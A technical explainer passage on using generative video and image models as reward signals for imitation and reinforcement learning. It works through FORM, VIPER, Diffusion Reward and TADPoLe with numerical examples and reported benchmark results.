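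Chang and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies, with states rather than images as observations. With 40 demonstrations, the two-legged Walker2d reached a return of 4,203, against 4,370 for the expert and 1,828 for the best competing method. They state that their method beat every baseline in all three environments, but with 10 demonstrations on HalfCheetah it scored 8,043, slightly below one baseline's 8,123. The assumption fails in common situations. When a gripper presses against a wall, many different motor commands produce the same picture, so a random policy can have high action entropy while the video barely changes.

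### A second model for the agent's own observations

The more general solution is to learn the agent's probabilities as well. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, did this two years before VIPER, with a method called FORM (Future Observation Reward Model). Its reward is

rₜ = ln p_expert(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) − ln p_agent(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

where p_agent is a model of what the agent's own observations look like. Neither model takes actions as input. Training works as follows:

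1. The expert model learns to predict the next observation in a fixed set of demonstrations, and then stays frozen.
2. The agent acts in the environment, and its observations go into a replay buffer.
3. The program draws sequences from the buffer and calculates the reward for each step with the two current models.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to improve the policy.
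5. The agent's model takes a training step on the same kind of data, so that it keeps up with the changing policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the agent walks 80% of the time, hops 15% and crawls 5%. Walking earns ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ −0.47, hopping ln(0.3/0.15) ≈ +0.69 and crawling ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ +1.39. The reward pushes the agent towards behaviours it does less often than the demonstrations do. When the proportions match, every behaviour earns 0 and the push stops. The average reward is always −KL(q, p), which is about −0.20 here.

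Subtracting the agent's model also removes a penalty for randomness that the agent can't control. Suppose that in the demonstrations the arm opens a drawer with probability 0.8 and leaves it closed with probability 0.2, and that the drawer holds one of ten objects at random. Under the log-likelihood reward, opening it gives ln 0.8 + ln 0.1 ≈ −2.53 and leaving it closed gives ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, so the agent learns to avoid the drawer. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge in VIPER that an agent may come to prefer states that minimize the model's uncertainty when the environment or the demonstrator is noisy. Under FORM, the two ln 0.1 terms cancel because the agent's model is just as uncertain about the object, so an agent that always opens the drawer gets −0.22 and one that never does still gets −1.61.

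#### Why ordinary reinforcement learning still works

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally treat the reward for a step as fixed, but FORM's reward changes with the policy because p_agent does. Jaegle and colleagues prove that the algorithm can ignore this dependence when calculating the direction of an update.

The three behaviours show why. Suppose a small update moves 0.01 of the agent's probability from walking to hopping. The logarithm of the walking probability falls by about 0.01/0.8, and that of the hopping probability rises by about 0.01/0.15. Averaged over what the agent does, the change is

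0.8 × (−0.01/0.8) + 0.15 × (0.01/0.15) = −0.01 + 0.01 = 0

In general this average equals the change in the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. The proof assumes that p_agent describes the current policy. In practice the replay buffer also contains somewhat older behaviour, but Jaegle and colleagues found that training stayed stable.

#### Is it an adversarial game?

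FORM has no discriminator like AMP's, and Jaegle and colleagues insist that it is not adversarial, because it minimizes a KL divergence rather than training two networks against each other.

Lee and colleagues study nearly the same reward, using the probability of visiting a state instead of the probability of a transition. They prove that the objective is equivalent to a zero-sum game between the policy and a model of the states it visits. The model raises the likelihood of what the agent does, which lowers the agent's reward, so the agent moves to states where the likelihood is low. Lee and colleagues warn that updating the two in turn may never converge. In the example above, an agent that fully optimized the current rewards would switch entirely to crawling, then to something else once its model had learned to give crawling a high likelihood. To avoid this, they train each side against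 the average of the other's past versions.

The remaining difference is important. The expert model stays fixed, and the agent's model is trained only to fit the agent's data. A discriminator, by contrast, can use any feature that separates the two datasets, including features unrelated to the task.

#### Results with and without irrelevant features

Jaegle and colleagues compared FORM with GAIfO (generative adversarial imitation from observation) on 13 DeepMind Control tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. Basic GAIfO failed on the three humanoid tasks, scoring below 5 where the experts scored between 737 and 906 and FORM scored between 691 and 783. But GAIfO with a tuned gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply, scored between 683 and 856 on those tasks. Across all 13 tasks, FORM's average was higher than this version's on four, equal on one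 and lower on eight, though the differences were often very small. In clean conditions, FORM therefore performed about as well as a well-tuned adversarial method.

The difference between FORM and GAIfO appeared when the observations contained irrelevant information. The researchers appended 8 or 16 binary numbers to each observation and kept them constant during an episode. In the demonstrations, these patterns came from a small pool, while the agent could get any pattern. With 8 extra numbers, FORM kept its performance even when the pool held only 10 of the 256 possible patterns, while the performance of GAIfO with the gradient penalty dropped significantly with a pool that small. With 16 numbers, GAIfO got worse even with a pool of 100 patterns, while FORM still did well on most tasks, with Humanoid Stand the main exception.

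The discriminator judges whether an observation as a whole looks like the expert's, so a pattern that never occurred in the demonstrations lets it identify the agent however well the agent moves. FORM's models predict the next observation from the current one. The pattern is already in the current observation and doesn't change, so it is easy to predict and has little effect on the reward. VIPER's likelihood is conditional in the same way, which may help explain why it also did better than an adversarial method.

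The observations in these experiments were lists of 6 to 78 numbers, such as joint positions and velocities, rather than video. Jaegle and colleagues expect that images would require larger models and cause further difficulties. Even without images, the expert model needed careful regularization. In one series of runs on the humanoid running task, the return was 266 when the expert model was trained to predict only one step ahead and 646 when it was trained to predict up to three. The expert model's likelihood on the training data was also a poor predictor of how well the agent would later imitate, so the only way to judge an expert model was to train an agent with it.

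A video version of FORM would need a second video model that keeps learning from the agent's frames during training. Like FORM, it would also have to recalculate rewards whenever it sampled data from the buffer.

### When the demonstrations are not worth copying

Matching the demonstrations is a sensible goal if all of them are good, and Escontrela and colleagues ensured this by keeping only the best episodes. For each DeepMind Control task, they ran the trained expert for 1,000 episodes and kept videos of the best 50. For each Atari game, they kept the best 100. In both suites, they also gave the video model a task label. Without it, the most probable behaviour in a dataset with many tasks might belong to a different task. The agent trained without the true reward, but the researchers had already used it to select the videos.

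Videos from the internet would show people of very different skill. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that exactly copies a mixture of demonstrators never does better on average than the best of them. Sampling from the model at a low temperature can do better. A temperature τ usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, which is what an entropy weight of b = τ does. The paper's proofs use a slightly different formula, but with either one the model picks the most common choice as τ approaches 0, effectively taking a majority vote.

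Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers that learned chess from records of human games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, which a vote cancels out, while a 1500 player isn't just a noisier version of a 2000 player. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the vote avoided a serious blunder.

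Concentrating on the most probable behaviour can therefore help if the demonstrators' mistakes differ from each other, but it makes things worse if the most common behaviour is itself a mistake. Suppose walkers always trip over a cable, while hoppers and crawlers always succeed. The agent that copies the mix crosses the room half the time, and the agent that maximizes likelihood never does.

An agent that maximizes the log-likelihood of whole videos also doesn't always make the choice most demonstrators made. Suppose 60% of the demonstrators take the left corridor and then split evenly over three routes, while 40% take the right corridor, which has a single route. Each complete route on the left has a probability of 0.2, against 0.4 for the one on the right, so the agent goes right even though most demonstrators went left.

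If some information about success is available, the agent can match a corrected distribution instead. Suppose the agent maximizes the success reward R minus β × KL(q, p), where β is now the weight of the penalty for departing from the demonstrations. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning language models, gives the optimum as

q(x) = p(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

With R = 1 for success, R = 0 for failure and β = 0.5, the agent would walk 12% of the time, hop 53% and crawl 35%. It would cross the room in 88% of attempts and still hop and crawl in the demonstrators' ratio of three to two. A smaller β would make it walk less often.

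## The model's uncertainty about the next frame as the reward

Diffusion Reward (Huang et al., ECCV 2024), like VIPER, uses a video model trained on demonstration videos, but the reward for an action does not depend on the frame that action produces. The model generates its own next frame from two past frames, and the reward is high when few different frames could plausibly follow.

### From two past frames to a number

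A VQ-GAN turns each 64 × 64 image into 64 tokens, using a codebook of 1,024 entries. The video model is VQ-Diffusion, a diffusion model for tokens that originally generated images from text and here receives past frames instead. For each step that the agent takes, the program does the following:

1. It gives the diffusion model the 128 tokens of two past frames as context.
2. It fills an 8 × 8 grid with random tokens.
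3. The model turns this grid into a predicted frame in 10 denoising steps.
4. The program uses the probabilities from those steps to estimate the log-probability of the frame that the model has just generated.
5. It standardizes the estimate by subtracting the average for the expert videos and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. It adds an exploration bonus (Random Network Distillation) and the sparse task reward.

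Step 4 estimates the negative entropy because the frame it scores comes from the model itself. An accurate estimate would take many generated frames, but Huang and colleagues use one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the gripper moving left and 0.1 to it moving right. Nine times out of ten, the generated frame shows the left move and the estimate is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. Otherwise, it is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. The average is −0.33, the correct negative entropy, but single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.66.

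The log-probability in step 4 is itself an approximation, based on the variational bound. For tokens, the bound has the form

ln p(frame | its least noisy version) − sum of KL divergences over the noisier steps

Each KL divergence compares the model's prediction of the next, slightly cleaner grid with the prediction given the finished frame. If the gripper can only go left, the model's predictions agree with the finished frame from an early step, so the divergences are small. If the gripper could go left or right, the model's early predictions cover both directions while the finished frame shows only one, so the divergences are larger and the reward is lower.

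The formula in Huang and colleagues' appendix adds the KL divergences instead of subtracting them. This is probably a misprint, because a worse fit would raise the reward if the code did the same. The estimate is also not strictly a lower bound on the negative entropy. The bound holds for noisy versions made by adding noise to the finished frame, but Huang and colleagues use the versions that the model passed through while generating it. Averaged over those, the paper's main formula equals the negative entropy plus a KL divergence, so it overestimates the negative entropy unless the model reverses the noising exactly.

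Standardization is necessary because the size of the raw entropy varies greatly between tasks. The full reward is

r = 0.05 × standardized entropy reward + 0.95 × exploration bonus + sparse task reward

The bonus has a weight of 0.95 but fades during training, so it does not make up most of the reward for long. Huang and colleagues set it to zero for the Adroit task of turning a pen in the hand, because searching for new states could make the hand drop the pen.

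Generating a frame for every reward slows training only moderately. On Adroit's door task, training this way ran at 86.4 frames per second, compared with 102.6 for VIPER and 117.4 with only the environment's reward.

### The actual frame counts one step later

The entropy of a prediction depends on the frames the model receives, so the frame the agent reaches next affects the reward only when it becomes part of the context for the following prediction. The table compares this reward with the log-likelihood reward, assuming that the model's probabilities are exact and that each move is a single outcome.

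| The model's prediction | What the agent does | Log-likelihood reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves: 1 | Stays still | 0 | 0 |
| Left: 0.5, right: 0.5 | Either move | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left: 0.9, right: 0.1 | Left | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Left: 0.9, right: 0.1 | Right | −2.30 | −0.33 |

At the 90:10 fork, the log-likelihood reward penalizes the unusual move heavily. The entropy reward gives both moves the same score and distinguishes them only by what follows. If the right-hand route soon leads back to scenes that experts often pass through, the agent loses no reward by taking it. This is an advantage when the demonstrations contain few examples of a good solution. But the entropy reward also doesn't penalize a sudden jerk of the arm when it happens, and never does if the resulting frames look ordinary.

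Reinforcement learning can cope with the delay because it maximizes the return rather than the immediate reward. In the published pseudocode, the reward stored with an action depends only on frames that precede the action, so the algorithm has to credit the action with later rewards. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward by only 1%.

The even split is a more serious problem. Suppose half of the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and both routes work. An agent at this point gets −0.69 whichever way it goes, while an agent in front of a frozen scene gets 0, the highest score that an entropy over tokens allows. The reward is therefore lower where there are two good solutions than where nothing happens. The table shows the same ordering for the log-likelihood reward, so replacing likelihood with entropy does not fix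 the problem.

Standardization doesn't remove the frozen scene's advantage either. If the expert videos average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the frozen scene gets +1 and the fork −1.3. A weight of 0.05 turns these into +0.05 and −0.065 per step, so a hundred still steps add up to 5, ignoring the discount. An environment reward of 1 at every step after the task is complete can easily outweigh this, but a reward of 1 given only once cannot.

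The example assumes that the model is certain about a frozen scene, but it may not be when the demonstrations contain few still frames. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* tested a similar case by duplicating frames in expert videos. Diffusion Reward rose by 0.9% on one set of robot videos and by 6.8% on another, so it would not discourage an agent from staying still.

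The same work also shuffled the frames of expert videos from Meta-World. VIPER's reward dropped by 10.2% after local shuffling and by 9.3% after whole chunks were swapped, while Diffusion Reward changed by −0.6% and +0.5%. VIPER's log-likelihood reward depends on whether each frame follows from the last, so a wrong order lowers it directly. Diffusion Reward's entropy reward depends only on whether the context leads to a narrow prediction, and two expert frames in the wrong order apparently still do. The entropy reward is therefore a weak guide to whether a task is progressing.

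### Do expert frames lead to narrower predictions?

The method assumes that predictions vary more after inexpert behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing a fraction of an expert's actions with random ones and measuring how much the generated videos differed from each other. The table gives two of their measures for the seven Meta-World tasks. SSIM measures how similar two images are, and LPIPS uses a trained network to measure how different they are.

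| Random actions | SSIM (higher = less varied) | LPIPS (lower = less varied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert) | 0.941 | 0.0171 |
| 25% | 0.901 | 0.0371 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.0421 |
| 75% | 0.844 | 0.0645 |
| 100% | 0.829 | 0.0597 |

The trend is clear, apart from a slight reversal in LPIPS at the end, but the spread within each row is large. LPIPS is 0.0171 ± 0.0166 for the expert and 0.0371 ± 0.0304 for 25% random actions. A single frame is therefore weak evidence of which policy produced it, and the reward works only on average over many steps.

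The model had seen the expert trajectories in this test during training, so low variety could reflect familiar footage as well as expert behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested expert videos that the model had not seen. The entropy reward stayed close to its best value, while VIPER's log-likelihood dropped noticeably even though the behaviour was equally good.

A reward can also score unseen experts highly only because it scores poor behaviour highly too. In the Adroit tasks, the diffusion model gave suboptimal behaviour higher rewards than VideoGPT did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the hand's many joints and to large differences between the scenes. Entropy still worked better than likelihood on these tasks with either video model.

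### Results on ten tasks

Huang and colleagues recorded 20 expert videos for each of the seven Meta-World tasks and 50 for each of the three Adroit tasks. The 140 Meta-World videos contain 5,039 frames, or about 36 each. The videos have no task labels, so the model has to infer the task from two frames.

Every method received the sparse task reward and trained with DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ. Results are averages over five runs. The baselines were the sparse reward alone, the sparse reward plus the exploration bonus, AMP, and VIPER with and without standardized rewards.

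The sparse reward alone was enough for easy tasks such as reaching a position, and the exploration bonus helped with moderately hard ones such as pushing a coffee mug. Neither solved Adroit's door and hammer tasks, where Diffusion Reward had its largest advantage. Huang and colleagues report improvements of 38% on Meta-World and 35% on Adroit over the best baseline, but these figures could be either percentage points or relative gains.

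VIPER did worse than both AMP and the exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues suspect that the log-likelihood, which varied greatly in size, drowned out the bonus. A standardized version of VIPER did better, especially on the coffee mug and pen tasks, but still fell short of Diffusion Reward. Some of the gap between VIPER as published and Diffusion Reward therefore comes from scaling rather than the choice between likelihood and entropy.

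Later reruns by other groups have not consistently reproduced Diffusion Reward's advantage. On 12 Meta-World tasks, *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* measured a success rate of 13.1% for Diffusion Reward, 39.9% for VIPER and 56.8% for the sparse reward with the exploration bonus. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* found Diffusion Reward better than the raw reward on two tasks and much worse on two others. One difference in the Meta-World rerun is that the agent chose a new action at every step, whereas Huang and colleagues repeated each action three times. Successive frames in the rerun therefore show less movement, which may leave the model with too little information about what the arm is doing.

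### New tasks and a real robot

Huang and colleagues also used the trained reward, without further training, on five Meta-World tasks that were not in the videos: pressing two kinds of button and opening a drawer, a faucet and a window. Diffusion Reward learned all five faster than the exploration bonus alone and beat VIPER on most of them. The appendix reports similar results on three more tasks.

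In the comparison with the exploration bonus, both agents had the sparse reward of the new task and differed only in the entropy term, so something in the model carried over. It may have been fairly general, since the arm, the table and the rendering were the same as in training. A model that makes narrow predictions when the arm moves smoothly towards an object, and broad ones when it flails, would help with many tasks without any information about the goal. Huang and colleagues similarly describe the benefit as a limit on the space that the bonus would otherwise explore. In a separate test on 15 unseen tasks, the reward still ranked better behaviour higher, but the differences were smaller than on the training tasks.

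On a real robot, they used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings without new attempts. A reward model first labels each recorded step, and the policy then learns from the labelled data. The task was to press a button with a Franka arm, using 50 expert demonstrations. The results in Huang and colleagues' bar chart, read in the order of its legend, are:

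| Training data | Diffusion Reward | Sparse reward | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 16 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Expert and suboptimal | 11 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

Diffusion Reward came first in both rows, but its five extra successes over the sparse reward could be due to chance with 25 attempts each. Its lead over VIPER is more convincing. Adding the suboptimal data, in which half of the actions were random, lowered the success rate with all three rewards. The policies learned only from existing recordings, so the experiment does not test whether the reward can help a real robot learn from its own mistakes.

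A second real-robot test, in which a hand picks up a bowl, compared 10 expert videos with 10 random ones. The expert videos got higher rewards, but the model had also trained on them.

### Entropy or useful randomness

Diffusion Reward replaces VIPER's transformer with a diffusion model and its likelihood reward with one based on entropy. Huang and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by training agents with all four combinations of model and reward, using the same image encoder throughout. Both changes helped, and using both worked best. The experiment covered only two tasks, Adroit's door and hammer, with three runs each. The full method had done especially well on those tasks, so the result may not hold for easier ones.

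Unlike VIPER's reward, the entropy reward is random, because it depends on which frame the diffusion model generates. When Huang and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the sampling noise to zero, performance dropped to about the level reached when the diffusion model's likelihood is the reward, which in their implementation is also deterministic. They conclude that the randomness helps the agent explore.

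Noise in the entropy estimate could help the agent explore. The program calculates each reward once and stores it in the replay buffer, so some situations get an estimate that is too high by chance. The agent returns to them until further visits bring the average down, and it sees more of the environment on the way. If this is the mechanism, the entropy itself may matter less than the noise, and a likelihood reward with random noise added might do equally well. Huang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

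Removing the sampling noise also changes more than the randomness, because the generated frames are no longer a fair sample of the model's predictions. Suppose that after one context the model predicts two possible frames with a probability of 0.5 each, and after another it predicts one frame with a probability of 0.5 and fifty others with 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.65, so the reward should be much higher for the first context. But if the model always generates a frame with the highest probability, the reward is −0.69 for both. The drop in performance may therefore come from losing the entropy estimate as much as from losing the randomness.

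In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues generated between one and four frames per reward and averaged the estimates, which keeps the entropy but reduces the noise. Results were similar with one, two or three frames. With four, learning stalled for a while in the middle of training, though the final performance was still satisfactory. They attribute the stall to the lower variance. But averaging three frames already cuts the standard deviation to 58% of its single-frame value with little effect on learning, and a fourth frame only lowers it to 50%. That makes a threshold at four frames hard to explain, and with three runs per setting the stall could be chance. If the averaged estimate still leads to good final performance, then much of the reward's benefit comes from the entropy signal, and the noise mostly affects how quickly the agent learns.

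Adding too much noise beyond the default also hurt results, and an intermediate level worked best. This fits the idea that some randomness is useful, but also the simpler idea that too much noise hides the signal.

Ten denoising steps worked better than 2, 5 or 20. One or two past frames were enough, and performance fell slightly with four or eight, possibly because the model had overfitted to the exact sequences in a small set of expert videos. That explanation is plausible for an entropy reward, since an overfitted model makes narrow predictions only after sequences it has already seen.

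### How much depends on the sparse reward

Huang and colleagues removed the sparse task reward to test whether the video model and the exploration bonus were enough on their own. Performance fell sharply, and they conclude that complex manipulation requires a signal of task completion. Performance fell less on the door task than on the hammer task, which they attribute to an overlap between the bonus and the goal, since an open door is also a new state.

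The bonus was just as important. On the door and hammer tasks, removing either the entropy reward (a weight of 1) or the bonus (a weight of 0) gave much worse results than a weight of 0.95. The entropy reward thus helps to narrow the agent's search, the bonus keeps it exploring, and the sparse reward identifies success. None of the three was sufficient on these tasks. This is a weaker claim than VIPER's, whose agents learned without any task reward, but the experiments used different environments, and VIPER did poorly on Huang and colleagues' tasks even with the sparse reward.

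The number of videos seems to matter less. The agent still did well on the hammer task when the reward model was trained on only 10 demonstrations per task. Finding a demonstrator for each task is easier if it only has to succeed ten times, but someone still has to provide a success signal during training.

### Predictability as a reward in later work

Mei and colleagues' 2026 survey lists both conditional entropy and prediction likelihood as rewards that come directly from a video model. Other recent work rewards predictability in different ways.

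*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* introduces DiTaR, which scores the frames that the agent produced. A generative model predicts a compact representation of a five-frame clip from the preceding frames and a written instruction. The score is φ = exp(−e), where e is the squared gap between the predicted and actual representations, and the reward is the current score minus the score four steps earlier. If the scene is permanently frozen, φ is constant, so the reward is 0 at each step before normalization, however predictable the scene is. Long predictable stretches don't accumulate reward, because the differences cancel out over the episode.

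In the test with duplicated frames, DiTaR's reward fell by 21.1% and 26.4% on the two sets of videos where Diffusion Reward's rose. Agents trained with DiTaR's reward succeeded 94.3% of the time on Meta-World, and using φ itself as the reward slowed learning on several tasks. Differencing explains only part of these results. Success fell to 67.2% when a simpler encoder replaced the one that filters out irrelevant visual detail. DiTaR also trained on a large collection of real robot videos, and its agents still received the sparse reward.

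*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) rewards predictable actions instead of predictable frames. Its reward is an ordinary task reward plus the log-probability that a learned model gives to the agent's action, based on the previous action and on representations of the states before and after. Regular, repeated movements therefore receive a higher reward than erratic ones. Because the added term scores the action the agent took, a jerky movement lowers the reward immediately. The method uses no demonstrations, so the task reward has to define what the agent should do.

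*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes a language model without using any correct answers. The only reward is the negative entropy of the model's own predictions, averaged over the tokens of its answer. Because this entropy comes from the policy itself, training can raise the reward just by making the policy's predictions more confident. In Diffusion Reward, the video model is frozen, so the agent can raise the reward only by reaching situations in which the experts' next frame is easy to predict.

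## Text prompts and denoising error as the reward

TADPoLe defines the task with a sentence, such as "a person standing", instead of demonstration videos. Its reward comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model with about 1.3 billion parameters, which Luo and colleagues use without fine-tuning.

### Two predictions of the same noise

After each action, the program does the following:

1. It renders the resulting frame and compresses it with Stable Diffusion's image encoder.
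2. It draws random noise and mixes it into the compressed frame. The noise level is a random number between 400 and 500, on a scale that runs to 1,000 (almost pure noise).
3. It runs the diffusion model on the noisy frame with the prompt and again without it, which gives two predictions of the noise.
4. It calculates two terms from these predictions and combines them:

alignment = (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)²
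reconstruction = (prediction without prompt − added noise)² − (prediction with prompt − added noise)²
reward = symlog(2000 × alignment) + symlog(200 × reconstruction)

The squared errors are averaged over all the numbers in the compressed frame. The function symlog(x) is ln(1 + |x|) with the sign of x, so it barely changes small values and shrinks large ones. The reward takes fairly little compute because the model never generates a finished picture.

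The alignment term is large when the prompt changes the prediction a lot, and the reconstruction term is positive when the prompt makes the prediction more accurate. To see how they can conflict, suppose a frame is a single number, the added noise is 1.0 and the prediction without the prompt is 0.6.

| Effect of the prompt | Prediction with prompt | Alignment | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
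| Misleads | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The alignment term is the same whether the prompt helps or misleads the model. Because this term has ten times the weight, the total reward in this example is higher when the prompt misleads the model than when it makes no difference.

### The reconstruction term as a log-likelihood ratio

For a perfect denoiser, the link between denoising errors and likelihood is exact. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that

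ln p(image | text) − ln p(image) = ½ × (error without the text − error with the text)

where the errors are averages over the random noise, added up over all noise levels. TADPoLe's reconstruction term is one sample from this sum, with a single draw of noise at a single level in the middle of the range. Real networks are not perfect denoisers. Kong and colleagues point out that the two errors enter with opposite signs, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

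Subtracting ln p(image) stops the reward from favouring an image just because it is plausible without the text. Suppose an empty lawn under a blue sky has a log-likelihood of −50, and −58 given the text "a person standing". A figure standing on the lawn is a more complicated picture, with a log-likelihood of −90, and −84 given the text. A reward based only on the likelihood given the text would be higher for the empty lawn (−58 against −84), but subtracting ln p(image) makes it higher for the figure (+6 against −8).

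By Bayes' rule, the log ratio also equals ln p(text | image) − ln p(text). The prompt stays the same throughout training, so the log ratio ranks frames by how probable the prompt is given each frame.

This fits awkwardly with Luo and colleagues' description of the term as a measure of how natural the behaviour looks. General plausibility raises both log-likelihoods and cancels out. A clumsy walk scores lower than a natural one only if the clumsiness lowers the frame's log-likelihood as a picture of "a person walking" by more than it lowers its log-likelihood as a picture in general. An exaggerated pose that could only be a walk might score higher than an ordinary walking pose.

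Diffusion models can also classify images using the same denoising errors. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) add noise to an image, use Stable Diffusion to predict the noise given each candidate caption, and choose the caption with the lowest average error. Without extra training, this method correctly classified 61.4% of a sample of ImageNet photographs. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 58.2% and 76.8%.

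A reward compares images for one caption, so it has to subtract ln p(image), which differs from frame to frame. The classifier can leave the term in because it compares captions for one image, and the term is the same for all of them.

Li and colleagues also found that the error varies a lot with the noise drawn, but the difference in error between two captions is much steadier if both use the same noise. TADPoLe has this advantage because both of its predictions start from the same noisy frame. But the classifier used up to 250 noise draws for each serious candidate, while TADPoLe uses one per frame and relies on reinforcement learning to average over many frames.

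### The alignment term and score distillation

The alignment term compares two predictions with each other and ignores the noise that the program actually added, so it is not a denoising error. It is not a log-likelihood ratio either, because it can never be negative, whereas the ratio is negative when the text makes an image less likely. Kong and colleagues prove that the two agree on average, if the denoiser is perfect and the images really do match their texts. The difference between them is

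reconstruction − alignment = 2 × (prediction without prompt − prediction with prompt) × (prediction with prompt − added noise)

and for matching pairs the right-hand side averages out to zero.

The squared gap has less variance than the ratio, which makes it useful in practice. Kong and colleagues used it to pick the true caption of an image over a version with its parts rearranged. This method was right 72.0% of the time in one test and 69.1% in another. An earlier method that used the denoising error itself was right 62.9% and 50.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is good independent evidence that the gap carries information about whether a text fits. But many of a learning agent's early frames don't match the prompt at all, and the proof doesn't cover them.

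Both terms go back to DreamFusion, a method that produces 3D models from text. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, render a 3D model from a random angle, add noise to the picture and let a frozen text-to-image model predict the noise. They first tried adjusting the picture to minimize the denoising error, but this did not produce realistic images, even when they optimized the pixels directly. The full gradient includes the derivative of the diffusion network, which is expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise levels. Leaving that factor out gives score distillation, in which the picture changes in a direction set by

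predicted noise − added noise

Poole and colleagues show that following this direction minimizes a weighted reverse KL divergence between noisy versions of the rendered picture and the diffusion model's distribution. Score distillation is therefore mode seeking. With classifier-free guidance of strength ω, the direction becomes

(prediction with prompt − added noise) + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

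TADPoLe squares these gaps. Poole and colleagues got better results with a large ω, and TADPoLe similarly gives the alignment term the larger weight.

DreamFusion uses the gap as a direction for updating the 3D model, so it needs a renderer that can pass gradients back to that model. *Articulated Kinematics Distillation from Video Diffusion Models* (2025) applies score distillation to moving figures with a text-to-video model. TADPoLe turns the gap into a numerical reward and uses reinforcement learning to find the actions, so it works with any simulator that can render images.

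A diffusion model's predicted noise is proportional to the slope of the log-density of the noisy picture. The gap between its predictions with and without the text is therefore proportional to the slope of the log-likelihood ratio, and the alignment term is proportional to the square of that slope. It is puzzling that TADPoLe gives a high reward for a large gap, because in DreamFusion a large gap means that the picture should still change a lot to fit the text.

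Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a frame that fits the prompt widens the gap, but this depends on the noisy frame still containing traces of what the prompt describes. They acknowledge that with too little noise, the reward may fall as the frame gets closer to the text. They therefore use a middle range of noise levels. They compared a matching and a mismatched prompt for one image, and a matching and a mismatched image for one prompt. The total reward was clearly higher for the matching pairs only in the middle of the noise range.

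### Sliding windows for speed and direction

An image model scores each frame separately, so its reward doesn't distinguish a fast walk from a slow one, or a forward walk from the same walk played backwards. An agent maximizes this reward by finding the highest-scoring pose and holding it. That is the right behavior for standing or kneeling, but for walking it means the agent is rewarded for freezing mid-stride.

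Video-TADPoLe replaces Stable Diffusion with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model that adds a motion component to an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. With a window of four frames, the calculation works like this:

1. The program takes frames 1 to 4, then 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and so on.
2. It adds noise to each window, and the model predicts the noise for all four frames together, with and without the prompt.
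3. Each frame in the window gets its own alignment and reconstruction terms.
4. Frame 4 belongs to four windows, as the last frame of one and the first frame of another. Its reward is the average of the four results.

The program needs to process each window only once, because the results count towards all four of its frames. But the reward for reaching frame 4 depends on frame 7, so the program can't calculate it until three steps after frame 4.

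Luo and colleagues used higher noise levels for video, between 500 and 600. Each frame has its own random noise, so the model can partly recover a frame from less noisy areas of its neighbours, without relying on the prompt. They tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best for each task. With 8 or more, agents learned a coherent, repeated motion, but their poses matched the text less well.

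### Standing, walking and the judgement of 25 viewers

The agents controlled a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog for 300 steps. Luo and colleagues gave the scene green grass and a blue sky, which presumably made it look more like the photographs Stable Diffusion was trained on. The table shows the true return, which the agents in the first three columns never received. The CLIP reward is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the frame and the prompt. The walking tasks use a video version of CLIP. Text2Reward uses a language model to write a reward function in code.

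| Task | TADPoLe | CLIP reward | Text2Reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 254 ± 9 | 247 ± 17 | 11 | 288 ± 5 |
| Humanoid walking (video version) | 146 ± 48 | 26 ± 40 | 3 | 275 ± 9 |
| Dog walking (video version) | 60 ± 9 | 15 ± 10 | 63 | 280 ± 3 |

For standing, TADPoLe did nearly as well as the true reward, though the CLIP reward was almost as good as TADPoLe. For walking, Video-TADPoLe did noticeably better than the CLIP reward, but it reached only about half of the possible return with the humanoid and a fifth with the dog. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the true reward depends on speed thresholds that a text prompt doesn't mention. The dog trained with the video version of CLIP held one pose, while the dog trained with Video-TADPoLe appeared to take steps.

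Luo and colleagues chose the weights of 2000 and 200 based on how well the humanoid stood and walked, so the true reward still influenced the result on those two tasks, and the dog is a fairer test of the weights.

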